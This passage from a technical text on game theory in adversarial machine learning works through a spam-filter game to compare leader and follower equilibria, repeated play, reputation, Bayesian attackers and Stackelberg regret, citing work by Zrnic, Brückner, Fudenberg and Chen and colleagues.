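The derivative, 1 − 3a, is zero at a = 1/3, and the learner then also chooses d = 1/3. The attacker's profit is 2/9 − 1/18 = 1/6, and the learner's cost is 2/9 + 1/18 = 5/18.

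| Who leads | Strictness | Volume | Learner's cost | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody (Nash) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| learner | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.056 |
| attacker | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.278 | 0.167 |

Both sides do better when the attacker leads than when they choose simultaneously, and the learner even does better than when it leads. An attacker who leads sends less spam because sending more would make the learner tighten the filter. The learner can then use a looser filter, which blocks less honest mail. When the learner leads, it needs a filter twice as strict to keep spam at the same low volume.

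This ranking does not depend on k. The learner's cost is k/(k + 2) if it leads, and lower by k/(2(k + 2)²) if it follows.

This result requires the attacker to stick to its volume. Against a strictness of 1/3, the attacker's best volume is 2/3, which would raise its profit from 1/6 to 2/9 and the learner's cost from 5/18 to 1/2. The attacker can't take back mail it has already sent, but it may be able to send more.

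### Choosing when to move

So far the order of moves has been part of the rules. In 1990 the economists Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky let the players choose it. In one of their games, two firms first announce, without seeing each other's announcement, whether they will act early or late. If they pick different times, the early firm leads and the late one follows; otherwise they move simultaneously.

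Applied to the filter game, this gives the following results, with the learner's cost first and the attacker's profit second:

| | Attacker early | Attacker late |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner early** | 0.375, 0.125 | 0.333, 0.056 |
| **Learner late** | 0.278, 0.167 | 0.375, 0.125 |

Moving early is a dominant choice for the attacker, meaning it is better whatever the learner does. It raises the attacker's profit from 0.056 to 0.125 if the learner moves early, and from 0.125 to 0.167 if the learner moves late. The learner has no dominant choice, but it can work out that the attacker will move early. Waiting then lowers the learner's cost from 0.375 to 0.278, so the attacker leads in the only equilibrium.

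If the two airlines of the previous section could choose when to set their numbers of flights, each would earn more by moving early whatever the other did, so both would move early and play Cournot's simultaneous game. When two firms set prices for different products, each prefers following to leading, and leading to choosing simultaneously. That timing game has two equilibria without randomisation, and a different firm leads in each. The filter game, by contrast, has a single leader because the attacker prefers to lead and the learner prefers to follow.

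### The slower side leads

Real providers and spammers keep adjusting to each other without announcing when they will move. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the relative speed of these adjustments determines who leads.

The slower side leads because its choice stays fixed long enough for the other side to respond fully. If a provider leaves a spam filter in place for many months, spammers have time to find the messages that best get past it, so the provider is in effect the leader. But when the provider retrains every few hours and spammers rewrite their messages once a week, the clicks a spammer gets that week depend almost entirely on the retrained filter. A spammer who understands this acts as the leader and picks the message that will do best after the provider has reacted.

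Ride-sharing drivers have exploited a fast opponent in this way. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on drivers who logged off together, waited for the platform's pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and logged back on.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, play approaches the learner-led equilibrium if the learner is much slower than its opponents, and the opponent-led equilibrium if it is much faster. To lead, the slower side must judge its choices by the results after the other side has responded. In the filter game, a fast learner reaches d = a each time the attacker changes its volume. An attacker that tries different volumes and compares the profits will find that 1/3 is best. If it instead adjusts its volume in small steps to raise its profit against the current filter, its incentive to send more is 1 − d − a. This equals 1 − 2a when d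 = a, so the attacker stops at the Nash volume of 1/2 even though it is the slower side.

### When both sides want the learner to follow

Zrnic and colleagues study people, such as loan applicants, who alter their data to get a higher score from a model. They find that both sides can prefer the learner to move second. In a version of their linear regression example with one feature x, the true outcome is x plus noise, and the learner predicts θ times the reported feature. People can all raise their reported feature by the same amount, up to 3.

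If the learner leads, everyone raises the feature by 3. The learner anticipates this and does best with θ = 0.1. People gain 0.3 in predicted score, and the learner's loss (half the squared error, excluding the noise) is 0.45. If people lead with a shift of m, the learner responds with θ = 1/(1 + m²), so their gain is m/(1 + m²). This gain is largest at m = 1, where it is 0.5 and the learner's loss is 0.25, so both sides do better than when the learner leads. As with the leading spammer, people hold back because a larger shift would make the learner rely less on the feature.

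The example works only if the learner can't add a constant to its predictions, as it could in standard regression. Since everyone shifts by the same amount, a learner with a constant could subtract the effect of the shift and lose nothing, whichever side moved first.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression, neither side does worse when the people lead, provided that only those with a negative label alter their data, and only within a limited distance. They also simulated both orders with 100 data points and one feature. The faster side made 200 updates for each update by the slower side, over 50,000 rounds. With a distance limit of 2 and positive labels for 10% or 50% of people, both sides did clearly better when the people led. With a limit of 1, or with 90% positive labels, the two orders led to the same equilibrium.

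In a second set of simulations, people could move any distance but incurred a penalty for moving. Both sides again preferred the people to lead, and the advantage of this order shrank as the penalty grew and positive labels became more common. These simulations confirm that simple learning rules can reach the predicted equilibria, but the simulated people have the goals that the theory assumes. Real spammers may have other goals, which could change the order the learner prefers.

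The learner chooses the order in this model, because Zrnic and colleagues assume that a large platform can measure how fast its users adapt and then update faster or slower than they do. If users could also choose their speed, the two sides might compete for the same role. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both want to lead, each may keep slowing down until they hardly interact. The filter game avoids this conflict, since a provider who retrains quickly and a spammer who changes slowly both get the role they want. In a zero-sum game, moving second is never worse than moving first, so each side has a reason to adapt faster than the other.

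### When more choice hurts the learner

The order of moves also affects which models a learner should consider. A model class is the set of models the learner can choose from, such as all neural networks of a certain size. In ordinary learning with unlimited data, a larger class can't hurt, because the learner can still pick any model from the smaller one. Handina and Mazumdar show that this still holds for a learner who leads, but can fail for one who follows or moves simultaneously.

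The filter game shows how a follower can lose by having more options. Suppose the learner's filter has only two settings, off (d = 0) and half (d = 1/2). Leaving it off costs a, and turning it on costs a/2 + 1/8, so the learner turns it on when the volume a exceeds 1/4. An attacker who leads does best to stay just below 1/4, for a profit of about 0.22, because above that volume it could earn at most 0.125. The learner's cost is therefore about 0.25, less than the 0.278 it gets with the full range of settings. With the full range, the learner responds to slightly more spam with a slightly stricter filter, which deters the attacker less than a jump from off to half.

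If the learner leads, its lowest possible cost is 0.375 with only the two settings (at d = 1/2), compared with 0.333 with the full range.

Handina and Mazumdar's own example of a follower is a linear regression with two features. People again raise their predicted scores by all shifting their data equally. The example compares a plain linear model with a larger class that adds the term exp(−‖x‖²), which is close to 1 for small inputs and close to 0 for large ones. With the linear model, people shift their data by a distance of 1, and the learner's loss is 0.5 (in units of the squared length of the true coefficients). With the larger class, they shift it by about 3.4, and the loss rises to about 0.78.

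For any fixed shift, the larger class gives the learner a lower loss. At a shift of 1, Handina and Mazumdar's formulas give about 0.20 instead of 0.50. But the learner can give the extra term a negative weight, which takes back most of what people gain from a small shift. People therefore move far enough for the term to vanish, which leaves the learner with badly distorted data. Adding a constant instead would remove the loss altogether. Whether a larger class helps the learner depends on how the extra models change the other side's behaviour.

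In simultaneous games, a learner can gain by giving up options if some outcome is better for it than the Nash equilibrium and no worse for the other side. Handina and Mazumdar prove that some smaller model class then gives the learner a lower loss, as long as the game has a single equilibrium and meets some smoothness and convexity conditions. The filter game illustrates this, though it doesn't meet all of these conditions. Suppose the learner installs software that can't go below a strictness of 2/3, and the attacker knows this. The learner would like to relax the filter further but can't, so the equilibrium is a strictness of 2/3 and a volume of 1/3. Because the software commits the learner to this minimum, its loss falls from 0.375 to 0.333, the same as if it had moved first.

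Another of their examples concerns people who object to a model that uses certain personal features. If the learner uses those features, a share α of the data becomes random noise. If it leaves them out, everyone reports honestly. Suppose there are two possible labels and a model without the disputed features is wrong 10% of the time. Any model is wrong on half of the random data, so once α exceeds 20%, the learner does better leaving the features out, even if using them would make the model perfect on the remaining data.

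This doesn't give designers of adversarial training a reason to prefer small networks. The learner moves first in adversarial training, so enlarging the class of networks can't raise the lowest possible worst-case loss, although training may fail to find the best network.

Handina and Mazumdar use the other side's cost function in their proof to construct the right restriction for the learner. For a learner who doesn't know that function, they propose trying several classes. The learner plays with each class until both sides have nearly settled, estimates its loss, and drops any class that is clearly worse than another. They prove that this finds the best class with high probability if each class leads to a single equilibrium and the other side keeps adjusting by small gradient steps. An attacker who knew about the trial could behave differently during it to steer the learner towards a class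 that suits the attacker.

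## Retraining and repeated play between patient opponents

An attacker who holds back during a trial to influence next month's filter looks further ahead than the players in most of the games so far. When the same two sides meet month after month, people call the situation "repeated", which can mean three different things.

In a retraining loop, the provider fits its filter to the latest spam and the spammer adjusts to the new filter, each responding only to the other's last move. In a repeated game, the two sides also play the same game every round, but each cares about its total payoff across rounds. In a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, they also care about the total, but their actions in one round change the game they face in the next. This happens in spam filtering when this month's mail becomes the training data for next month's filter.

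### Retraining against the last move

Cournot already described a loop of the first kind, in which two sellers take turns adjusting their quantities to each other. In the airline market, if one airline starts with 60 flights, the rival schedules 30, the first cuts back to 45, the rival increases to 37.5, and both numbers approach the equilibrium of 40. They converge because each airline cuts only half a flight for every flight its rival adds.

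In the filter game, the attacker responds to a strictness d with a volume of 1 − d, and the learner then retrains to that volume divided by k. One full turn therefore changes the strictness from

d to (1 − d)/k.

The equilibrium strictness is 1/(1 + k), and each turn multiplies the distance from it by −1/k. The loop converges only if k is greater than 1, which means the learner weights blocked mail heavily enough to react mildly. With k = 2 and no filter at the start, the strictness goes to 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125, approaching 1/3. With k = 1/2, any start other than the equilibrium ends with the filter alternating between off and full strictness.

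With k = 1, the distance stays the same for ever. From d = 0, taking turns leads through the same cycle as responding simultaneously:

| Last move | Strictness | Volume | Learner's cost | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attacker floods the open filter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| learner blocks everything | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| attacker stops sending | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| learner switches the filter off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

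If each of the four situations lasts equally long, the learner's average cost is 1/2, compared with 3/8 at the Nash equilibrium, and the attacker's average profit is 0 instead of 1/8. Smaller swings raise the learner's cost by less. If the strictness starts at a distance e from 1/2, the learner's average cost is 3/8 + e²/2, so a filter that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 gives the learner an average cost of 0.38.

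Partial steps help here too. If the learner moves only halfway to its best response each time, the loop converges for any k above 1/3, and with k = 1 it reaches the equilibrium in a single turn.

When a learner can add every past attack to its training data and update the filter, Brückner and colleagues suggest a different model, in which both sides play the same simultaneous game repeatedly. If both sides work out the equilibrium each time, their moves don't cycle. The retraining loop cycles because each side acts as if the other will repeat its last move, and with k = 1 that expectation keeps turning out wrong.

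### An attacker who plans the training data

Now suppose the provider retrains between campaigns, using only the previous campaign's mail. With k = 1, the filter's strictness this month equals last month's volume. The spammer sees the filter before sending.

If both numbers start at 1/2, a myopic spammer, who cares only about the present month, keeps sending 1/2 and earns 1/8 every month. A patient spammer can earn more by sending nothing for a month. The provider then trains on mail without spam and switches its filter off. The next month the spammer sends at full volume and earns 1/2. The next filter blocks everything, so the spammer skips again. The spammer averages 1/4 a month, twice its Nash profit, while the provider's average cost doubles to 3/4.

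The spammer will skip that first month only if it values future profits enough. The discount factor δ is the weight of next month's profit relative to this month's, so a profit two months ahead has weight δ². Alternating has a discounted value of δ/2 + δ³/2 + …, which exceeds the value of earning 1/8 every month if δ is above 1/3.

Skipping a month helps the spammer because it changes the training data. The provider can reduce this benefit by training on the last two campaigns together. A spammer that alternates then faces a strictness of 1/2 every month, at which full volume earns nothing. To get the filter switched off, it would have to stay silent for two months, which lowers its average payoff to 1/6. A provider that also looked ahead would suspect a quiet month, and finding the best strategies for both sides would then require solving the whole stochastic game.

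Brückner recognises that the learner may add the previous round's test data to its training set, but he assumes that both sides minimise their costs separately in each round. This assumption rules out deliberately skipping a month.

### How patience can produce restraint

In a repeated game, only the players' memory carries over between rounds. A strategy therefore specifies what to do after every possible history, and a player can make its future behaviour depend on how the other behaves now. The discount factor δ can also include the chance that there will be another round. A spammer who expects a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to survive the month with a probability of 80% has a δ of at most 0.8.

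Suppose both sides of the filter game choose simultaneously in each round and then see each other's choices. They keep strictness and volume both at 1/3, which would be the outcome if the attacker moved first. If either side deviates, both play the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game in every later round.

The learner has no reason to break the arrangement, because 1/3 is its best response to a volume of 1/3. The attacker could raise its profit from 1/6 to 2/9 by sending 2/3. It would gain that once and then earn 1/8 a round. Restraint is better if

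(1/6)/(1 − δ) ≥ 2/9 + δ · (1/8)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives δ · 7/72 ≥ 1/18, so the attacker holds back if δ is at least 4/7. Both sides then do as well as if the attacker led, although neither has made a binding commitment.

The punishment is credible because each side is playing a best response while it lasts. A threat to block all mail forever after a breach, for example, would not be credible. Blocking would leave the attacker with no profit, so the attacker would stop sending mail. The learner would then lose 1/2 a round by running a filter that had nothing to block, and would do better to relax the filter. An attacker who knows this won't believe the threat.

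Friedman (1971) proved in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. They do so by threatening to play that equilibrium forever if anyone deviates.

### The folk theorem

Players can sustain still more outcomes if they use harsher punishments. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it plays its best response. In the filter game, the learner can hold the attacker's profit to 0 by blocking everything, and the attacker can hold the learner's cost at 1/2 by sending everything. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than its minimax payoff.

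The early version of the folk theorem allowed threats that nobody would want to carry out. Such threats are hard to make credible because punishing someone can hurt the punisher. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) give an example in which the punisher loses 2 a round while the player being punished gets 0. The punisher will then keep punishing only under a stronger threat, whoever carries out that threat needs a stronger one still, and so on. Players who discount the future can't keep increasing the threats, because rounds far in the future hardly matter to them.

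Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players is to have both punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original arrangement. Anyone who departs from the punishment starts it again. In the filter game, the learner could block everything for one round while the attacker sends at full volume into the closed filter and loses 1/2. The learner is willing, since full strictness is its best response to full volume. The attacker accepts the loss if it is patient enough to value the return to 1/6 a round, which requires

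−1/2 + δ · (1/6)/(1 − δ) ≥ 0,

or δ of at least 3/4. The punishment is shorter than permanent Nash play but demands more patience, because the attacker has to take part in it.

With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem also requires enough variety in the possible payoffs to reward each player separately for punishing others. The theorem fails in their example of a three-player game where all players always earn the same amount as each other.

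The folk theorem allows many outcomes. For example, the learner could switch its filter off in return for a volume of only 1/4. The learner's cost would be 0.25 and the attacker's profit about 0.22, so both would do better than at 1/3. The attacker would be more tempted to cheat, though, and the threat of Nash play would deter it only if δ were at least 3/4. Very patient players can also get stuck at a strictness of 0.9 and a volume of 0.1, which is worse for both than the Nash equilibrium. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe the set of equilibrium outcomes in such theorems as essentially unrestricted, so the theorem shows that restraint is possible but does not predict it.

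In a zero-sum game, patience cannot lead the players to an outcome that both prefer to the equilibrium, because whatever one side gains the other loses.

### A last round that everyone can foresee

The arrangement at 1/3 collapses if both sides know when the game will end. In the last round, the attacker has no future payoffs to lose, so it stops holding back, and the only equilibrium is 1/2 for both. In the second-to-last round, the players know they will play Nash next whatever they do now, so the threat of Nash play doesn't deter them there either. The same reasoning extends back to the first round, even if there are a thousand rounds.

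This argument relies on the filter game having only one Nash equilibrium. The earlier game of strict and lenient filters has two when the spammer can't see the filter. In one, the filter is strict and the spammer sends a trickle, which gives the provider 3 and the spammer 1. In the other, the filter is lenient and the spammer sends a flood, which gives the provider 1 and the spammer 3. A lenient filter and a trickle would give both players 2, but either player could then get 3 by changing only its own action.

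They can still manage this in the first round of a three-round game. They play lenient and trickle in that round, then play each equilibrium once. Each side gets 6 in total if neither discounts the future. If one side cheats in the first round, both remaining rounds use the equilibrium that is worse for the cheater, who ends up with 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The threat works even though the game has a known end, because there are two equilibria and the players can credibly finish with either one.

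Doubt about the opponent can also prevent the collapse of cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin consider players who are almost certainly rational but might be of a type that keeps to an arrangement until someone breaks it. Rational players then keep to it too until a limited number of rounds remain, and in a long game those rounds hardly affect the average payoff. But Fudenberg and Maskin can support any outcome the folk theorem allows by choosing a different type of unusual player, so the doubt does not narrow down what the players will agree on.

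### Bad months and false alarms

So far each side has seen exactly what the other did. A provider can't see a spammer's total volume, only signs of it such as complaints, which also rise for other reasons. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this problem in a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's sales. A low price can mean that someone has oversold or that demand was weak. The members must answer a low price with a price war anyway, because otherwise they would all oversell and blame demand.

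The filter game shows how much this costs. Suppose the attacker chooses between keeping to 1/3 and sending 2/3, and both sides see whether complaints are high or normal. Complaints are high with probability q if the attacker holds back and with probability p if it doesn't. After high complaints, both play Nash for ever. The attacker now holds back if

δ ≥ 4/(4 + 3p − 7q).

With perfect information, p = 1 and q = 0, and this is 4/7 again. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, it rises to 2/3. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, the attacker would need a δ of 1, so no amount of patience is enough. False alarms weaken restraint because the attacker has less to lose from cheating if the arrangement will soon break down anyway.

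A permanent punishment is also wasteful, since a false alarm eventually triggers it. With δ = 0.9, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, three rounds of Nash play are enough to deter the attacker, after which both players return to 1/3. The attacker's average discounted profit is then about 0.158, compared with 0.147 under permanent punishment and 0.167 without false alarms.

Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, give conditions under which the folk theorem holds despite this kind of noise. The main one is that the players can choose actions for which no deviation by one player produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by another. The players can then tell, over time, who deviated. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, contrast this with partnerships in which the partners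 see only a good or a bad result. A bad result doesn't show who shirked, so both partners have to suffer for it, even when neither shirked.

### Does spam filtering repeat in this sense?

Brückner treats each month as a separate game because spammers rent botnets and want a profit from each campaign. He adds that credit card fraudsters who accepted a poor result now for a better one later would raise their risk of getting caught in the meantime, and that a spam filter can't perform badly this month to perform better later. In his series of one-shot games, each side uses what it learned from earlier rounds but doesn't give up anything to do better in later ones.

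His point about the filter does little to weaken the case for the arrangement at 1/3, since the learner gives up nothing there. Only the attacker has to wait for its reward, so the botnets matter more. A spammer who rents one for a single campaign and may never return has a δ near 0. But an operator who rents a new botnet every month for five years still has future rewards to consider, so renting by the campaign doesn't by itself make an attacker short-sighted.

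The number and anonymity of mass spammers are a stronger reason to doubt that they restrain themselves. If a hundred spammers send equal amounts and one doubles its volume, the total rises by 1%, which a provider can't distinguish from an ordinary busy week. Even if the provider noticed, a stricter filter would punish the other ninety-nine as well. Brückner's conclusion therefore seems right for mass spam, even if many spammers stay in business for years.

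The case changes when a platform can recognise the people it deals with. Sellers on an online marketplace may keep the same account for years, and the platform can close that account after a breach. In the filter game, an attacker who faced this penalty would earn nothing after cheating, and it would hold back if

1/6 ≥ (1 − δ) · 2/9,

that is, if δ were at least 1/4 instead of 4/7. Brückner himself mentions providers that filter their own customers' outgoing mail, where a sender who ignores the filter is likely to lose the account. The penalty works only if opening a new account is costly, because otherwise the sender can return under another name.

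### A patient learner and a stream of short-lived attackers

Often only one side is long-lived. An email provider may face a new spammer every month, and each one knows how the filter has behaved but doesn't care about the future. Fudenberg and colleagues study games of this kind. A short-lived player always plays a best response to what it expects in the current round, so it can't take part in an arrangement that requires it to hold back. For example, a short-lived spammer that expects a strictness of 1/3 sends 2/3.

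The order of moves within a round can change the outcome. In Fudenberg and colleagues' example, a short-lived player cooperates if it moves first and the patient player can punish it immediately, but cheats if both move simultaneously or if it moves second. A provider that can cut off a sender in the middle of a campaign has the advantage of being able to punish immediately.

Otherwise, the learner can only choose among points where the attacker is playing a best response. The best of these is a strictness of 2/3 with a volume of 1/3, which is the outcome of leading and gives the learner a loss of 1/3 a month. The learner is now the one tempted to cheat, because if spammers expect 2/3 and send 1/3, it can relax the filter for a month and reduce that month's loss to 5/18. If later spammers respond by expecting Nash play forever, its loss rises to 3/8 a month. The learner therefore stays strict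 if δ is at least 4/7, the same threshold as for the patient attacker.

The learner-led outcome can also be an equilibrium between two patient players, but only if the plan ignores breaches by the attacker. The attacker earns 1/18 when the learner leads and 1/8 under Nash play, so it would cheat if cheating ended the arrangement. Friedman's theorem therefore doesn't cover this outcome.

But staying strict is only one of many equilibria. If every spammer expects a strictness of 1/2 regardless of what the provider has done before, the provider's best choice is 1/2.

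### Reputation

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed that a little doubt about the patient player removes the bad equilibria. If its opponents see even a small chance that it will always play the pure strategy to which it would most like to commit, then its payoff in every Nash equilibrium is at least close to its Stackelberg payoff, and any shortfall vanishes as δ approaches 1. A player that isn't the committed type can get this payoff by imitating that type.

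To see why, suppose that spammers in the filter game start with a 1% belief that the provider's software is permanently set to 2/3, and that an ordinary provider chooses 2/3 every month. If spammers expected this choice with probability π in a given month, then by Bayes' rule, seeing it multiplies their belief in the fixed setting by 1/π. That belief can't rise above 1, so starting from 1%, it can grow by a factor of at least 1/0.9 at most 43 times. Spammers can therefore give a strictness of 2/3 a chance of 90% or less in at most 43 months.

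In every other month, spammers expect a strictness of more than 0.6 and send less than 0.4, which keeps the provider's cost below 0.356. In the 43 bad months, the cost is at most 0.556, its level when spammers send everything. Those months matter little to a sufficiently patient provider. Repeating the argument with 99% instead of 90% allows up to 458 bad months but brings the cost in the others below 0.336, close to the Stackelberg cost of 1/3.

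By this calculation, the provider may also need to be very patient for the argument to hold. If the 43 bad months all come first, its average discounted cost could be as high as 0.43 at δ = 0.99, above the Nash cost of 0.375. At δ = 0.999, it is at most 0.364. These are worst cases, and spammers may learn much faster. A provider that updates its filter daily can build a reputation more easily than one that updates it once a year.

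Manea's *Reputation* contrasts this result with the folk theorem for the same players. If everyone knows the patient player's payoffs, that player can end up with anything above its minimax payoff. A small chance that the player is a committed type eliminates the low payoffs. Manea's formula for the Stackelberg payoff assumes that an indifferent opponent chooses the response worst for the patient player, as in the pessimistic version of the Stackelberg game.

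Reputation is harder to build when the best commitment is random. A company that chooses its malware scanners at random reveals only which ones it used, not the probabilities. Fudenberg and colleagues show that when opponents can't observe the probabilities, the best payoff a patient player can reach may be lower, if everyone knows its payoffs. Opponents have to punish the action with the higher immediate payoff later, or the player would always choose it, and these punishments reduce its average payoff. The loss can disappear if opponents think the player might be one that randomises with fixed probabilities.

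Opponents must also be able to see the relevant behaviour. Fudenberg and Levine modify their result for rounds in which the players don't move simultaneously, because different strategies may then look the same to an opponent. For example, a provider may plan to tighten its filter after a flood of spam, but spammers who never send a flood won't learn of this plan.

Muthukumar reviews further limits on reputation. The opponents' initial beliefs must give enough weight to the right kind of committed player. If they suspect a harmful type of player and see the player's actions imperfectly, they may respond in a way that leaves the player worse off than having no reputation. Her own application reverses the roles. The party that generates the data has the long-term reputation, and the learner is the follower who draws conclusions from that data.

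She also objects that the classical theorems explain why a patient leader eventually gets its Stackelberg payoff but give no simple rules for getting it. They assume that all players start with the same beliefs, and they are little help in working out how much of a reputation a leader has after a hundred rounds. A spammer with no agreed prior has to estimate the filter's behaviour from a few hundred test results.

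## Learning about the opponent over many rounds

Most of the models so far assume that the learner knows the attacker's payoffs. To drop that assumption in the filter game, let the attacker value each unit of delivered spam at v, so that its profit is

v · a(1 − d) − a²/2

and its best volume is v(1 − d). The original game has v = 1. Now only the attacker knows v. The learner can work with the odds of each possible value, or it can try to infer v from what the attacker does.

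### A prior over the attacker's costs

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013) took the first approach in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*. Their learner has a prior, a probability distribution over the attacker's possible objectives.

Suppose v is either 0.2 or 1 with equal probability, and both sides choose simultaneously. The average volume against strictness d is then 0.6(1 − d). With k = 1, the learner's best strictness equals the average volume, so d = 0.375. An attacker with v = 0.2 sends 0.125, and one with v = 1 sends 0.625. This is a Bayesian equilibrium because the learner's strictness is best on average and each type of attacker's volume is best for its v. A learner who prepared only for v = 1 would choose 0.5 and block more honest mail.

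Only the average volume matters here, because the learner's loss is proportional to volume. In regression the loss is usually squared error, so the spread matters too. If half of all attackers shift a correct prediction by 2 and the rest leave it alone, the mean squared error is 2. If every attacker shifted it by the average amount, 1, the mean squared error would be only 1. A learner who plans for the average attacker therefore underestimates the damage.

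In the regression game, the learner has a prior over the weights c′ᵢ, which measure how much the attacker cares about each item, but doesn't know their actual values. The attacker's strategy assigns an altered dataset to every possible list of weights. In equilibrium, the learner's model minimises the learner's expected cost under the prior, and each altered dataset minimises the attacker's cost for the corresponding weights. If the prior gives one list a probability of 1, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

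Großhans and colleagues found conditions under which there is exactly one Bayesian equilibrium. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021) write in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* that those conditions cover only quadratic costs and that the original algorithm was not guaranteed to converge. They extend the result to a class of convex, smooth costs, which lets them use the logistic loss. They describe the equilibrium by a variational inequality, the kind of condition used in Rosen's uniqueness proof. It holds when no player can lower its cost by moving a little in any permitted direction. The problem generally has infinitely many unknowns, because the attacker needs an altered dataset for every list of weights. If the prior allows only three types of attacker, three datasets are enough, and ordinary methods can solve the problem. Guo and colleagues give algorithms for such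 cases that provably converge.

### Two kinds of regret

A learner who moves first in every round can infer v from the attacker's responses instead of relying on its prior. If the attacker responds to a strictness of 1/2 with a volume of 1/8, then v must be 1/4, and the best strictness for a leader, 2v/(1 + 2v), is 1/3. One observation is enough because the learner knows the form of the attacker's profit and the attacker responds honestly. With a real filter, the learner has to try different models and see how well each performs.

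Regret measures how well such a learner does. It is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. There are two versions, which differ in whether the attacker would have responded to that other choice. Let dₜ be the learner's choice in round t, rₜ(d) the attacker's response to d in that round, and ℓ the learner's loss:

external regret = Σₜ ℓ(dₜ, rₜ(dₜ)) − min over d of Σₜ ℓ(d, rₜ(dₜ))

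Stackelberg regret = Σₜ ℓ(dₜ, rₜ(dₜ)) − min over d of Σₜ ℓ(d, rₜ(d))

External regret leaves the attacker's past actions as they were. Stackelberg regret lets the attacker respond afresh to the alternative. In the filter game with v = 1, a learner who uses the same strictness in every round can have none of one and a good deal of the other:

| Strictness | Volume | Cost per round | External regret per round | Stackelberg regret per round |
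|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.042 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.056 | 0 |

The Nash strictness of 1/2 is a best response to the volume it draws, unlike the leader's strictness of 2/3.

Chen, Liu and Podimata (2020), in *Grinding the Space*, prove that the two goals can conflict completely. In their example, the learner has two classifiers, A and B, and people can alter their data slightly after seeing which one is in use. These are the error rates:

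| | Data altered in response to A | Data altered in response to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors by A** | 20% | 90% |
| **Errors by B** | 5% | 25% |

A is the better choice, since its error rate when in use is 20% and B's is 25%. But B would have had an error rate of only 5% on the data collected while using A, so the external regret of a learner who uses A grows by 0.15 per round. A learner who always uses B has no external regret, because A would have done much worse on the same data.

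The 90% figure arises mainly because three quarters of the items are acceptable but lie just on the wrong side of A's boundary. When A is in use, the people who submit them adjust their data and pass. When B is in use, they pass without adjusting anything, and A would reject all of that unadjusted data. A provider that compares candidate filters on last month's mail runs the same risk, because senders wrote that mail for last month's filter.

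### Learning a classifier from altered data

Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm, GRINDER, to achieve low Stackelberg regret. In each round, the learner commits to a linear classifier. A person sees the classifier and reports an altered version of their data point, at most a distance r from the original. The learner then sees the altered point and its true label, but never the original point. It knows r, but not exactly what people gain from a favourable decision or what it costs them to alter their data. Each person responds only to the present round.

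The limit r lets the learner evaluate classifiers it didn't use. If it receives a point z, the original point lies within r of z. Whatever the person would have reported to another classifier lies within r of the original, and so within 2r of z. If that classifier's boundary is more than 2r from z, every possible report falls on the same side as z, so the learner knows whether the classifier would have been right. It can't tell for classifiers with boundaries closer to z.

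GRINDER divides the space of classifiers into regions and splits them further as reports arrive. It picks a region at random, favouring those with low estimated losses, and then picks a classifier from that region. The algorithm observes losses in some regions more often than in others, so it divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it, which makes the estimates right on average.

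If V is the volume of the whole space of classifiers and u the volume of the smallest region, the Stackelberg regret after T rounds is at most of the order of

√(T · log(V/u) · log(T·V/u)).

For a fixed V/u, the average regret per round therefore falls to zero at a rate of roughly 1/√T. But some sequences of data produce regions so small that the bound is too large to be useful. Chen and colleagues prove that part of the dependence on V/u is unavoidable, because for any algorithm some sequence causes a regret of at least √(T · log(V/u))/(9√2). If V/u is a million, this minimum is about 29 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds.

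The upper bound assumes that the algorithm can compute the exact probability of observing each loss, which is difficult. Chen and colleagues used estimates in simulations, and GRINDER still did better than the methods they compared it with. The algorithm also needs the true label of every message, which email providers lack because recipients report only some of their spam.

Knowing more about the game's structure makes learning easier. In the fraud-detection games of Roussillon and Loiseau, a few parameters describe the defender's equilibrium classifiers. A defender who updates these parameters after each decision has very little regret, and this regret doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with the number of features.

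### Choosing among classifiers in repeated play

Retraining a large neural network after every round is often impractical, so in *Playing to Learn Better* (Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick, 2020) the learner chooses among networks it has trained in advance. The learner doesn't know how heavily the attacker has altered each batch of data. It estimates how likely each level of alteration is by repeatedly playing a Bayesian game against a simulated attacker, searching ahead through possible sequences of moves and updating its beliefs after each trial. It then weighs each network's expected accuracy against a cost for using it.

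The researchers trained a network on 560,000 Yelp reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They then made two hardened versions, each trained further on 200,000 reviews in which an attack had replaced one or two influential characters. In the tests, 98% of the reviews came from a single level of attack. The table compares the most hardened network with the mixture that the game selected, using the version of the search that also tries less explored moves:

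| Characters replaced | Accuracy of the most hardened network | Accuracy of the mixture | Share of decisions by the most hardened network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0% | 93.2% | 27% |
| 1 | 87.8% | 87.2% | 36% |
| 2 | 81.5% | 80.6% | 51% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 72.2% | 40% |

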